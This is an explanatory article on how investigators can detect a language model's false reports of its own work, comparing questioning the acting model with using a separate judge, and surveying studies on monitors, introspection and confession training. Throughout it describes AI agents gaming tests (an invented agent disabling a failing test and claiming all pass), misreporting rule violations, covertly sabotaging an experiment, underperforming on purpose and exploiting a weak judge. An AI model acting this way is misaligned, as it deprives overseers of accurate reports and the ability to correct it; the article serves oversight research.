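# Questioning a Language Model About Its Own Deception or Having a Separate Instance Judge the Transcript

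## Questioning the acting model and asking a separate judge

People now give language models long tasks, such as repairing software, sorting email and searching through documents. When the model finishes, it usually reports on what it did, and sometimes the report is false. An investigator who suspects this and does not want to redo the work by hand can question the model in the same conversation or give a transcript of the conversation to a separate judge. The judge may be a second copy of the same model or a different model.

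The model that did the work may still have information that the transcript lacks, while a separate judge has the advantage of not having written the suspect report. Experiments can measure how much either advantage helps, but most vary only one or two of several factors, and readers need to keep track of which ones to interpret the results correctly.

### Weights, instances and turns

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that its developer sets during training. An instance is one run of those weights on one piece of text. Thousands of instances can run on the same weights at once, but none has access to another's text. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the stretch of tokens that an instance can take into account at one time. An instance has no information beyond those tokens and the weights.

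Chat and agent programs divide the context into turns. User turns hold what a person or another program sends, and assistant turns hold what the model wrote. A system prompt at the top often contains the developer's standing instructions. An agent's assistant turns also contain tool calls, which are requests to open a file or run a command. The results come back as further text. Special markers separate the turns, so anything placed in an assistant turn looks like the model's own past output, whoever wrote it.

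Many current models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but users rarely get to read it. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning, and users can get at most a summary written by a different model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which users can request a summary but can't see the raw reasoning.

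### A disabled test

The rest of this comparison uses an invented example. A company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing software and make sure the tests pass. (Tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves correctly.) The agent edits the code and runs all 42 tests. One, which checks how refunds are rounded, still fails. In its hidden reasoning, the agent writes that it cannot find the cause and that skipping the test would produce a run with no failures. It adds a line to the test file that disables the refund test, runs the suite again, and gets 41 passes and one skip. It then tells the user that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass.

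The **acting model** is the model that produced the conduct, with the original conversation still in its context. To question it, the investigator adds a user turn to the end of that conversation, asking "Did every test run and pass?"

A **fresh instance** has the same weights as the acting model but starts with an empty context. The investigator pastes the transcript into a user turn and asks something like "Did the agent in this session report its test results accurately?" A **different-model judge** can receive the same message but has different weights.

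### Whose weights, which context, what authorship

Suppose the acting model denies skipping anything and a different-model judge spots the disabled test at once. This result wouldn't establish that the judge's independence made the difference. The two set-ups differ in their weights, in where the judging happens, and in what the text implies about who edited the test file, and any of these could explain the result.

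Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, designed their experiments to separate these factors. They tested three arrangements for where the judging takes place. In the first, the model writes a code patch and rates it in the same response. In the second, the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user asks for a rating as a follow-up. In the third, the baseline, the patch appears in the user turn of a new context as a proposal attributed to no one. The wording of the request is nearly the same in the baseline, which asks about "a proposed code patch", and the follow-up, which asks about "the above patch".

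A prompt can convey authorship to the judge in two ways. It can state it outright ("you wrote this", "another model wrote this"), or it can imply it by putting the action in an assistant turn. An investigator could paste the billing session into a new context and add the sentence "You were the agent here." The new instance would then be told that it took the actions, but they would not appear in its own assistant turns. Khullar and colleagues needed this distinction to study self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

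The implied authorship can also be false. Researchers often insert text that the model never generated into an assistant turn, which is called prefilling, so that they can show every judge the same fixed examples. Judging is on-policy when a model judges output it generated itself, and off-policy when the output comes from another source, as it does here. A prefilled experiment can look exactly like questioning the acting model, even though the model being questioned did not do what it is asked about.

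This can also happen by accident. Anthropic's documentation covers conversations that switch models partway through, for instance when a safety classifier causes a refusal and another model takes over. If the switch came after the false report but before the investigator asked "Did you skip a test?", the question would go to a model that had inherited the conversation but had not skipped the test itself.

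### What "the same model" means the next day

OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains that each request to a model is independent and stateless, so the acting model does not keep running between the incident and the questioning. A program continues a conversation by supplying the earlier messages again. If the investigator comes back the next morning, the service can run the weights over the old tokens with the new question at the end, perhaps on a different machine.

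Whether this loses anything depends on how the model computes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers and compute an internal state for every token at each layer. To save time, services store two products of these states, the keys and values, in a KV cache. The model can recompute everything in the cache from the same tokens, so the cache holds no extra information about the original session. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six open models. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, each time taking the most probable next token, and the outputs matched exactly. The models were small (135 million to 4 billion parameters), though the argument depends on their architecture, not their size.

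In practice the match is only approximate, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of operations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares runs across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. A small numerical difference can swap the two most probable tokens, after which the texts diverge. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software routine that computes attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, and got different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. An acting model might therefore admit to disabling the test on one run and deny it on the next just because of rounding, which is a good reason to ask more than once.

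A fresh instance that reads a pasted transcript does not reconstruct the states that produced the edit disabling the test, even though its weights are identical. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) explains in its background section that, in this kind of transformer, a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. The edit originally followed the company's request and the agent's own earlier steps. In the judge's context, the judge's instructions and a user-turn marker come before the transcript, so the model computes different states for the same words.

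Philosophers also disagree about what a user is talking to. David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that it is a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, not the abstract model or a piece of hardware. *The Artificial Self* argues that the entity's boundary can be drawn coherently in many places, including around the instance, the model or the persona. The thread is the convenient unit for an investigator because it determines which tokens are available, and therefore which states the model can recompute.

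The thread may have gaps, however, and hidden reasoning is the most important one. Services differ in what they do with it once the model has answered:

- For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* instructs developers to drop the reasoning from later turns once the model has given a final answer.
- By default GPT-5.6 reuses available reasoning from all turns, while earlier OpenAI models use only the current turn's, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*.
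- Claude Opus models from 4.5 on and Claude Sonnet models from 4.6 on keep it, as Anthropic documents, and the service strips it automatically for older ones.

If the service strips the reasoning, neither the acting model nor a fresh instance has access to the passage in which the agent decided to skip the test. The original states behind the final report are also lost, because the model recomputes them from a text without that reasoning. If the service keeps the reasoning, the acting model has an advantage over any judge an outside investigator can set up, because the model's context contains the full reasoning and the investigator can give the judge a summary at best. A developer that has the raw text can remove this advantage by giving that text to the judge.

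Investigators can also damage the conversation themselves, for example by adding "answer honestly" to the system prompt before asking about the tests. On the newest Claude models, Anthropic checks whether everything before a block of reasoning is unchanged, and after such an edit the service may reject the request or drop the reasoning. New instructions therefore have to go at the end. In long sessions, agent programs often replace old turns with a summary to save space. A model questioned after that is not much better placed than a fresh instance given a summary to read.

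| | Acting model | Fresh instance | Different-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Those that disabled the test | The same | Others |
| Form of the session | Earlier turns of its own conversation | Quoted material in a user turn | Quoted material in a user turn |
| Internal states | Close to the originals, if no text is missing | New ones, from a different context | New ones, in a different network |
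| Hidden reasoning | Present if the service keeps it | Whatever the investigator supplies | Whatever the investigator supplies |
| Typical question | "Did you disable any test?" | "Did the agent disable any test?" | "Did the agent disable any test?" |

### What was done, whether it was wrong, and why

"Did the model deceive the user?" bundles together three questions that call for different evidence.

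The transcript records most of what the agent did, including the tool call that edited the test file and the sentence claiming that all tests pass. Whether this was wrong depends on the standard applied. If the company's instructions had allowed agents to skip tests with known faults, the edit would have been legitimate and only the wording of the report could be faulted. It is hardest to establish why the agent did it. The model may have produced the sentence to hide the failure, or it may have misread the test output or treated a skipped test as a passed one. Without the hidden reasoning, the transcript is consistent with all three explanations, and only the first is deception in the ordinary sense.

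Studies often include only one of the questions. Khullar and colleagues, for example, ask for ratings of correctness and security risk and for decisions on whether to approve a patch. All of these concern whether the action was acceptable.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a grading scheme at OpenAI, described in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, that illustrates how the answers to these questions can differ. They use "confession" to mean a separate report, requested after the main answer, in which the acting model states where it failed to comply. The report lists the objectives a good answer should have met, with a verdict on each, and then any uncertainties or conflicts. A separate judge model sorts the confessions into five classes. In the top class, the acting model names an objective and admits that the bad behaviour violated it. In the next, it mentions the behaviour but does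 not connect it with any failed objective. In the other three, it expresses uncertainty about whether the behaviour occurred, leaves it out, or denies it.

So "I added a skip marker to the refund test" would count only as an admission of the act. A confession can also omit the motive. In some of the OpenAI tests, the model had a reason to underperform because a high score would have stopped its deployment, and Barak and colleagues describe confessions that admit to wrong answers without giving that reason. Researchers who only count whether the model "confessed" have to specify which of these admissions they accept.

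### Scoring a judge

Suppose investigators have nine finished coding sessions and know that in four of them the agent disabled a test and hid that it had done so. The other five are honest. A judge gives each session a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The deceptive sessions get 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the honest ones get 7, 4, 2, 2 and 2.

If the investigators flag every session that scores 6 or more, they catch three of the four bad sessions and wrongly flag one of the five honest ones. The **miss rate**, the share of bad sessions not flagged, is therefore 25 percent, and the **false alarm rate**, the share of honest sessions flagged, is 20 percent. Lowering the threshold to 3 reduces the miss rate to zero but doubles the false alarm rate to 40 percent.

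Both rates change with the bar, so researchers also report a figure that does not depend on it. **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the judge scores a random bad case as worse than a random good one, with ties counted as half. The nine sessions give 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one bad and one good session. The bad session has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect judge would get 1.

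A judge can become much less useful in practice without any change in its AUROC, which matters for this comparison. Suppose moving the judge into another context makes it more lenient, lowering every score by two points. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.85. But with the threshold still at 6, the judge now misses two of the four bad sessions.

How far to trust a single flag also depends on how common the misconduct is. If 40 sessions in 4,000 contain a concealed skip, a judge with the 25 and 20 percent rates above catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 792 honest sessions, so only about one flag in 27 is correct.

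When questioned, the acting model usually answers yes or no, which leaves very little to rank. Studies of admissions therefore tend to rely on two error rates, the miss rate (how often the model denies a real skip) and the false alarm rate (how often it admits to a skip that never happened).

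## What the acting model can know that a reader of the transcript cannot

The transcript of the billing session shows that the agent disabled the refund test. The acting model could have an advantage only on questions the transcript leaves open, such as whether the agent meant to hide the failure, or whether it would have left the test alone if the company hadn't asked for a clean run.

Barak and colleagues argue that the acting model does have an advantage over a reader of the transcript. As it writes each word of a confession, its attention draws on the internal states of the original run, which contain more information than the words do. When the agent wrote the skip marker, the network had already combined the company's request, the failing test and the agent's plan into long lists of numbers, but a judge reading the transcript sees only the word "skip". Part of that combined information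 may never have been put into words, even in the hidden reasoning.

How much the acting model's extra knowledge helps is unknown. In January 2026, the OpenAI researchers wrote that they hoped to investigate whether a model's confessions are more accurate about transcripts it generated itself than about another model's.

### What counts as privileged access

**Privileged access** is information about a model's workings that the model can use and an equally informed outsider cannot. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the comparison with an outsider is essential. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping patient's temperature, shows them the thermometer when they wake up, and asks whether they have a fever. The patient can answer correctly, but so can anyone else who looks at the thermometer. Similarly, a billing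 agent that rereads its own transcript and concludes that it skipped a test is using information available to anyone else who reads the transcript.

The definition also has to account for computation, because a developer with the weights and the tokens can recompute every state the acting model has, so none of those states is strictly private. Song and colleagues therefore require a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation. Asking a model a question takes much less computation than training a tool to read its internal states.

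An investigator also needs to know whether an advantage comes from the model's weights or from the states of the original run. Only the acting model has those states, but a fresh instance has the same weights, so starting a new conversation loses nothing if the advantage comes from the weights.

### Moving the same model out of its original context

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured the contribution of the original run by keeping the weights the same and changing only the context in which the model processed the transcript.

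Their main task uses forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The model answers A (the poster is in the wrong) or B (the poster isn't), with reasoning switched off. The researchers run each post twice, once plain and once with a hint, in which the user mentions leaning towards one of the answers. They keep only the cases where the model gave the hinted answer. A case is positive if the plain run produced the other answer, meaning the hint changed the model's answer, and negative if the plain run produced the same one. Both kinds of transcript consist of a post, a hint and a letter that agrees with the hint, and the judge never sees the plain run, which would show whether the hint made a difference. In the billing example, the equivalent question is whether the agent would have disabled the test without the pressure to make everything pass.

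The judge in this experiment is a monitor made from a small set of extra weights called an adapter. The researchers switch the adapter on only after the conversation has ended, so it works from states that the unmodified model computed. They then ask in a new user turn, "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" They train the monitor on roughly 7,000 to 8,000 labelled cases to answer yes or no. To check that such an adapter can read internal states, the researchers added a random vector, with either a plus or a minus sign, to the states of one model. The monitors learned to report the sign even though the vector left no trace in the text.

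They trained separate monitors for four contexts, all of which had to predict what happened in the original run:

- **Original:** the conversation exactly as it took place.
- **System-prompted:** the same turns, word for word, after a system prompt explaining that they are a replay of an earlier run.
- **Serialized:** the same text inside a single user turn, with tags marking the user's message and the model's response.
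- **Paraphrased:** the same conversation format, with a post that another model has reworded.

The serialized context is close to what a fresh instance receives when an investigator pastes in a transcript. The original context is a replay, because the researchers saved the tokens and recomputed the model's states from them. They compared recomputed states with live ones on only one model, where the monitors performed almost identically on both. This supports treating a model questioned later as the acting model.

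These are the AUROCs on the forum posts, averaged over five training runs:

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, system-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
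| Monitor, original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On every model, the monitor performs slightly better with the original context than with the strongest altered context. The difference ranges from 0.004 to 0.014, where 0.014 means ranking 14 more pairs correctly out of every thousand. For Gemma-4-12B, the confidence interval includes zero. Rewording the post lowers the score much more, by 0.07 to 0.10, so the monitor's performance depends more on the exact words than on whether they are presented as a conversation or as a quotation.

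A second task is closer to the billing example. An agent retrieves a proposed code change and decides whether to accept it, but the retrieved data contains a planted instruction to accept. The monitor has to predict whether the agent would have rejected the change without that instruction. The original context scored 0.94 on Qwen3-14B and 0.80 on Gemma-4-12B, again about 0.01 above the best alternative. Here the serialized version did worse, at 0.91 and 0.74. That version also omitted the agent's tool instructions, so the flattened format may not be the cause, but an investigator who pastes in an agent's session could easily omit them too.

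The original states matter more for the 13 to 18 percent of test posts where rewording the post changed whether the hint made a difference. These are presumably close calls, where the model's answer depends on small details of phrasing. Every method did worse on these posts, but the monitor with the original context still had the highest average on all four models, often by a much wider margin than on the full set.

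The "answer margin" records how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer to the alternative during the original run. If the preference was weak, the hint probably decided the answer. A developer could log this number and give it to any judge, and on the full set of posts it does nearly as well as a trained monitor. On the posts where rewording mattered, however, its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. It was also nearly useless for Qwen3-14B in the code-review task, with an AUROC of 0.56, although on Gemma-4-12B it slightly beat the monitor.

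Oldfield and colleagues also found a benefit from the original states when they trained monitors on the plain runs to predict whether a hint would have changed the answer. The states therefore contain useful information beyond any trace left by following the hint, and some of it seems to concern how firmly the model held its answer in the first place.

All of these monitors use the acting model's own weights, so the experiment can't show how well a different model would have judged the transcripts. It does suggest that a fresh instance trained as a monitor and given the exact text loses very little by not being in the original conversation.

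### Why a plain question gets so much less

The self-report row in the table comes from the acting model as an investigator would find it, with no adapter or extra training. It gets the original conversation, the original system prompt and the same question as the monitors. Oldfield and colleagues compare the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token, which gives a graded score they can rank. The model doesn't reason first or write out an answer.

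On Qwen3-14B, this self-report scores 0.64, while a monitor starting from the same states scores 0.96. In the code-review task, the self-report is close to useless, scoring 0.46 on Qwen3-14B and 0.57 on Gemma-4-12B.

The gap is possible because "the information is there" only means that some calculation on the network's states would produce the right answer. To give that answer, the model's later layers have to perform the calculation and connect the result to the word "Yes". Ordinary training does little to train them to do this, because it rewards answers that sound right, and a model can produce a plausible answer about whether a hint swayed it without using the relevant states. The adapter supplies the missing connection, and confession training tries to build it by rewarding honest reports.

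Some of the gap doesn't depend on the original states, though, because a monitor trained on thousands of labelled examples also learns which kinds of post tend to be close calls. The monitor for paraphrased posts reached 0.88 on Qwen3-14B without receiving the original wording. So 0.24 of the 0.32 gap between the untrained self-report and the best monitor could be closed without the original run.

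*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, includes this difficulty in its privileged access hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model can reach internal variables that outside analysis can't reliably recover, but only "under appropriate elicitation". A customer of a hosted service can't attach an adapter to the billing agent, so the first row of the table applies, and a "no" from the agent is weak evidence that pressure played no part.

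### Guessing one's own temperature

Song and colleagues compared all three kinds of judge on one question about sampling temperature. A language model gives every possible next token a score. A program then divides the scores by a number called the temperature, converts the results to probabilities and draws a token. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first comes up 98 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, 88 percent at 1 and 73 percent at 2. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

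The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind today's best. In the first study, each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game) and then judged, in the same response, whether its temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence and some for a crazy one. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They seem to have judged the style of the sentence and reported that judgment as a fact about themselves.

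The second study took sentences from the low and high ends of the temperature range. It compared the self-reflections with two sets of outside judgments, one from the same model in a new context and one from the other three models. The outside judges were given each sentence and a description of the prompt that produced it. None of the three methods beat chance, and self-reflection did no better than judgment by a different model.

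The null result on temperature, however, is weak evidence about whether a model has access to its motives. The program applies temperature after the network has finished its calculation, so no internal state records the setting. The acting model's only evidence of it would be that the program kept drawing tokens to which the model had given low probability, and a single short sentence provides little of that evidence. A decision to disable a test, by contrast, comes from the network's own calculations, and its internal states could well contain something about the reason.

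The first study applies better to the billing agent. If the investigator asks the agent whether it was trying to hide the failure, it may judge from how its final message reads, as the models in that study did, without consulting any internal state. A smooth, confident report could then lead it to give a sincere-sounding denial.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known positive result is older and comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations. In a typical question, the researchers give the model the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and ask for the second character of what it would write next. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model has to answer without reasoning in writing first, and the researchers check the answer by having it continue the sentence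 in a separate context.

Researchers trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that the examples weren't all that mattered. On tasks that were not in the training data, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

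Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a related effect, in which models trained to explain their behaviour described it better than the training target did, although they were never trained on how that behaviour had shifted.

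Binder and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the model simulates itself, working out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then reading off the letter. If so, the advantage comes from the weights rather than from having been in a particular conversation, and a fresh instance of the billing agent would have it too. The result is evidence for using the same model as a judge, but it has no bearing on whether to question the model in the original conversation.

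A model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour is also narrow. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, they failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. The advantage disappeared on the task nearest to misconduct, which was predicting whether a model would give in to pressure such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent.

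Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also found no advantage for the acting model, this time in more natural settings. Their program searches responses to real users' prompts for odd behaviour, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the program renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. On new investigations, Claude Opus 4.8, given only the transcript and the question, scored within 0.03 AUROC of the models trained on their own behaviour, the largest of which had 397 billion parameters. For this kind of question, a strong judge that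 is a different model can replace a model specially trained to predict itself.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach the opposite conclusion with a different test. A model makes a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. Other models then predict what it would decide about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The explanation's score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that it produces. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the score is 30 percent, because the predictors gained 6 of a possible 20 points. Models' own explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations from models of other families. The gap also appeared for Gemma 3, which has no hidden reasoning to draw on.

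The advantage is small but statistically clear.

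## How often the acting model admits what it did

An internal state that reflects why the agent disabled the refund test helps an investigator only if it affects the agent's answers. Some models nearly always report their misconduct accurately, while others usually misreport it. Accuracy also depends on how the investigator asks and whether the developer has trained the model to confess.

In an early demonstration published in 2024, Olli Järviniemi and Evan Hubinger simulated a company that used a language model as its assistant. When an auditor asked the assistant about its earlier violations, it denied them. That model is now several generations old, so the result shows that such denials happen but is weak evidence of how common they are today.

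### What agents report by default

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, measured how often four recent open-weight models admit what they did. The agents carry out simulated office tasks, such as exporting data or granting system access. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, and that fact determines whether the agent may take a critical action. At the end, the agent reports on its own conduct to the user in the same conversation, so the results are on-policy for the acting model. A judge model compares the report with a log of what happened. The researchers count a report as false only if it misrepresents events, and they classify reports that merely omit the violation separately.

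| | Gemma-4-26B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse-Glimmer-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violates after reading the deciding fact | 13% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| False reports, among those that follow a violation | 5% | 7% | 46% | 71% |
| Violation with a false report, share of all episodes (approximate product) | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Gemma breaks the rules most often but rarely misreports it, while Muse seldom breaks them but usually gives a false account when it does. An investigator who has reason to suspect a particular session needs the second row, and someone estimating how many false reports a large collection of sessions contains needs the third.

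These agents had the facts in front of them when they wrote their reports. Fayyazi and colleagues closely examined a pattern in which the agent takes the forbidden action and then asks for permission, usually as if it had not acted yet. If permission is denied, the agent reports that it couldn't do the task for that reason. In the billing example, the agent would disable the refund test, ask the company whether it may disable it, and, when refused, report that it left the test alone as instructed. After such requests, 80 percent of reports were false, and inserting the true activity log just before the report lowered that share only to 71 percent.

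Across 1,081 violations, 70 percent of reports were false when the agent had asked for permission after acting, compared with 8 percent when it hadn't. Much of that gap comes from differences between models, because Muse often asks late and misreports about 70 percent of its violations whether or not it asks. After the researchers adjusted for model and task, a false report was 2.8 times as likely when the agent had asked late. A late request is still a useful warning sign, and a judge can spot it by checking the order of the request and the action in the transcript.

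### Asking directly

An agent asked for a report can choose what to include, but if it is asked specifically about something it did, it has to disclose the act, refuse to answer or say something false.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which specific questions seem to have led a model to admit what it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as a research agent in a simulated AI laboratory and had objected to an experiment. In the paper's main transcript, Gemini secretly undermined the experiment, then posted a summary describing a successful run with no operational errors. The project lead, played by an auditing program, asked whether the run had used the approved materials, whether the summary left out any local changes, and whether she should treat the run as the one the team had reviewed. Gemini then disclosed what it had done, and later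 wrote that the questions "left me no room to lie by omission".

That remark is the model's own account of its motives and has the usual problems of such accounts. The change in its behaviour is easier to verify, because the summary omitted the intervention and the answer to the direct questions included it. But a single transcript can't establish how often direct questions work. Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario, and the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures. In 12 of the 20 runs, though not this one, it also wrote that the situation might be a test. An agent that suspects a test could treat a formal question at the end as the part being tested, and answer more honestly than it would elsewhere.

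Direct questions work much less well when they are about what a model would do in a hypothetical situation. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own harmful behaviour with what they did. Direct self-reports had almost no correlation with behaviour (0.04), and on two of the tests the models denied almost everything. The models also understated the harm. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about AI assistants in general, which suggests that the word "you" in an incriminating question causes some of it. An investigator should therefore ask the billing agent what it did to the refund test, rather than whether it would disable one.

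### Rewarding the confession separately

Ordinary training does little to encourage a model to report its own failures. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rewards some more than others, and training makes the more highly rewarded kinds more likely. If the billing agent is rewarded for appearing to fix the bug, it can lose that reward by honestly mentioning the skipped test.

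OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this cost. The training goes as follows:

1. The model receives a task and writes its main answer, which earns a reward for correctness, helpfulness and the other usual qualities.
2. A system message at the end of the same conversation asks for a confession.
3. A separate reward model scores only the confession. It checks whether the list of objectives is complete, whether the verdict on each is accurate, and whether the report covers the uncertainties.
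4. Training applies this second score to the confession alone, so no admission can lower or raise the reward for the main answer.

Barak and colleagues compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line on which a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the crime. The billing agent would keep its reward for the apparent fix and earn another for reporting the skip. Nobody has to know beforehand whether the agent complied, because the reward model only assesses how sound the confession's evidence is, so a developer can add the step to any training task, including the many that have no answer key.

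OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, on a small scale, and tested it on tasks that it hadn't met in training and that were designed to provoke misbehaviour. The false negative rate, averaged over the tests, was 4.4 percent. This is the share of all runs in which the model both failed to comply and didn't confess, like the third row of the table above, not the share of misbehaving runs in which it didn't confess. The model would have concealed about 9 percent of its misbehaviour if it had misbehaved in half of the runs, but 44 percent if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them. The first possibility is closer to OpenAI's account, which describes the model as very likely to confess when it has misbehaved.

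Barak and colleagues later compared the model before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had not misbehaved, it was already mostly right before training, either stating that it had behaved well or not raising the matter. When it had misbehaved, the untrained model more often wrote that it was unsure whether it had. After training, it admitted in many of these cases that its behaviour had violated an objective. Most of the tests followed this pattern. Deliberate underperformance appeared to be an exception, because the confessions often left out the motive.

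### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

The reward model that scores confessions is also a language model, and a model can learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues accept this but argue that an honest confession is the easiest way to get a high score even when the reward model is fallible.

Suppose a coding task is so hard that the model has a 10 percent chance of solving it honestly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests. Training will then favour the trick. The model must also write a confession, and a false claim of innocence would fool the judge half the time. But the model can instead admit the cheat and point to the line of code that tricks the tests. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing than by lying. The difficulty of the original task no longer matters, because admitting to a cheat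 is easy even when doing the work properly is hard.

An admission also makes checking easier. A judge that reads "I added a skip marker to the refund test" can verify that one claim instead of searching the whole session for anything that might be wrong. According to Barak and colleagues, the more blatant and deliberate the misconduct, the easier it should be for the model to supply convincing evidence of it.

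The researchers tested the idea by deliberately using a weak judge. The model had to write texts in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training the model learned to exploit this, for instance by writing "(12)" after a sentence with a different number of words. The judge became worse at detecting failures in the main answers, and its scores for them rose while a stronger evaluator found that their true accuracy was falling. The same weak model also judged the confessions, but these became more accurate during training. By the end the model confessed in nearly 100 percent of the cases where it had failed. Its confessions were also highly accurate when it had met the requirements, so it hadn't simply learned to confess every time.

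So a judge can train a model to report honestly on its work even if the model can deceive the judge about that work. But the experiment is a favourable case for the method, because once the model states that the first sentence doesn't have 12 words, even a judge that counts poorly can check that one sentence.

### A false "this is fine"

Critics of the proposal agree that an admission is easy to check but object that a false denial isn't. If a confession lists no problems, or lists a trivial fault as the worst one, the judge can refute it only by examining all of the original work, which the confession was supposed to make unnecessary.

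Their objection is strongest when the misconduct is subtle. Suppose the billing agent has tampered with a measurement in a complicated way, and the judge has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing if the confession omits it. An honest explanation would be so involved that the judge has a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding it and marking the confession as inaccurate. A confession that omits the tampering then gets full marks 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for an honest one, so the training rewards the omission. A heavier penalty for omissions can reverse this, but with these numbers the penalty for an omission the judge catches would have to be more than fifty times the penalty for a misunderstood explanation.

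A developer can also make the judge stronger by letting it reason for longer than the model it is judging, or train on tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat, where the developer knows what an honest confession should contain. Planted tasks only help if the honesty carries over to other tasks, and a capable model may learn to distinguish planted tasks from the rest. The original argument clearly holds for the disabled refund test, because anyone can confirm a skip marker by opening a file. It also holds for the weak-judge experiment, so that experiment doesn't settle what happens when misconduct is hard to explain or find.

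The OpenAI researchers acknowledge two other limits. The first is that the model confessed less reliably when it was honestly confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to such cases. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that a model has to recognise its own defects before it can disclose them. A billing agent that misread the test output and counted a skipped test as a pass would not know it had anything to confess. A confession that reports no wrongdoing is therefore better evidence against a deliberate skip than against an accidental one. This assumes that the apparently confused cases really were confused, since skilful concealment could look much the same.

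The second limit is that a model may report honestly only on what it is asked about. Because a confession has a fixed structure, Barak and colleagues expect it to be worse than a chain of thought at revealing problems nobody anticipated. They also gave confessions to a separate monitor, either alongside the chain of thought or in place of it. In many tests a monitor with the confession did worse than one with the chain of thought, but in some the confession helped. Some of these tests were about whether a hint had influenced the answer, and confession training doesn't reward a model for reporting that sort of fact.

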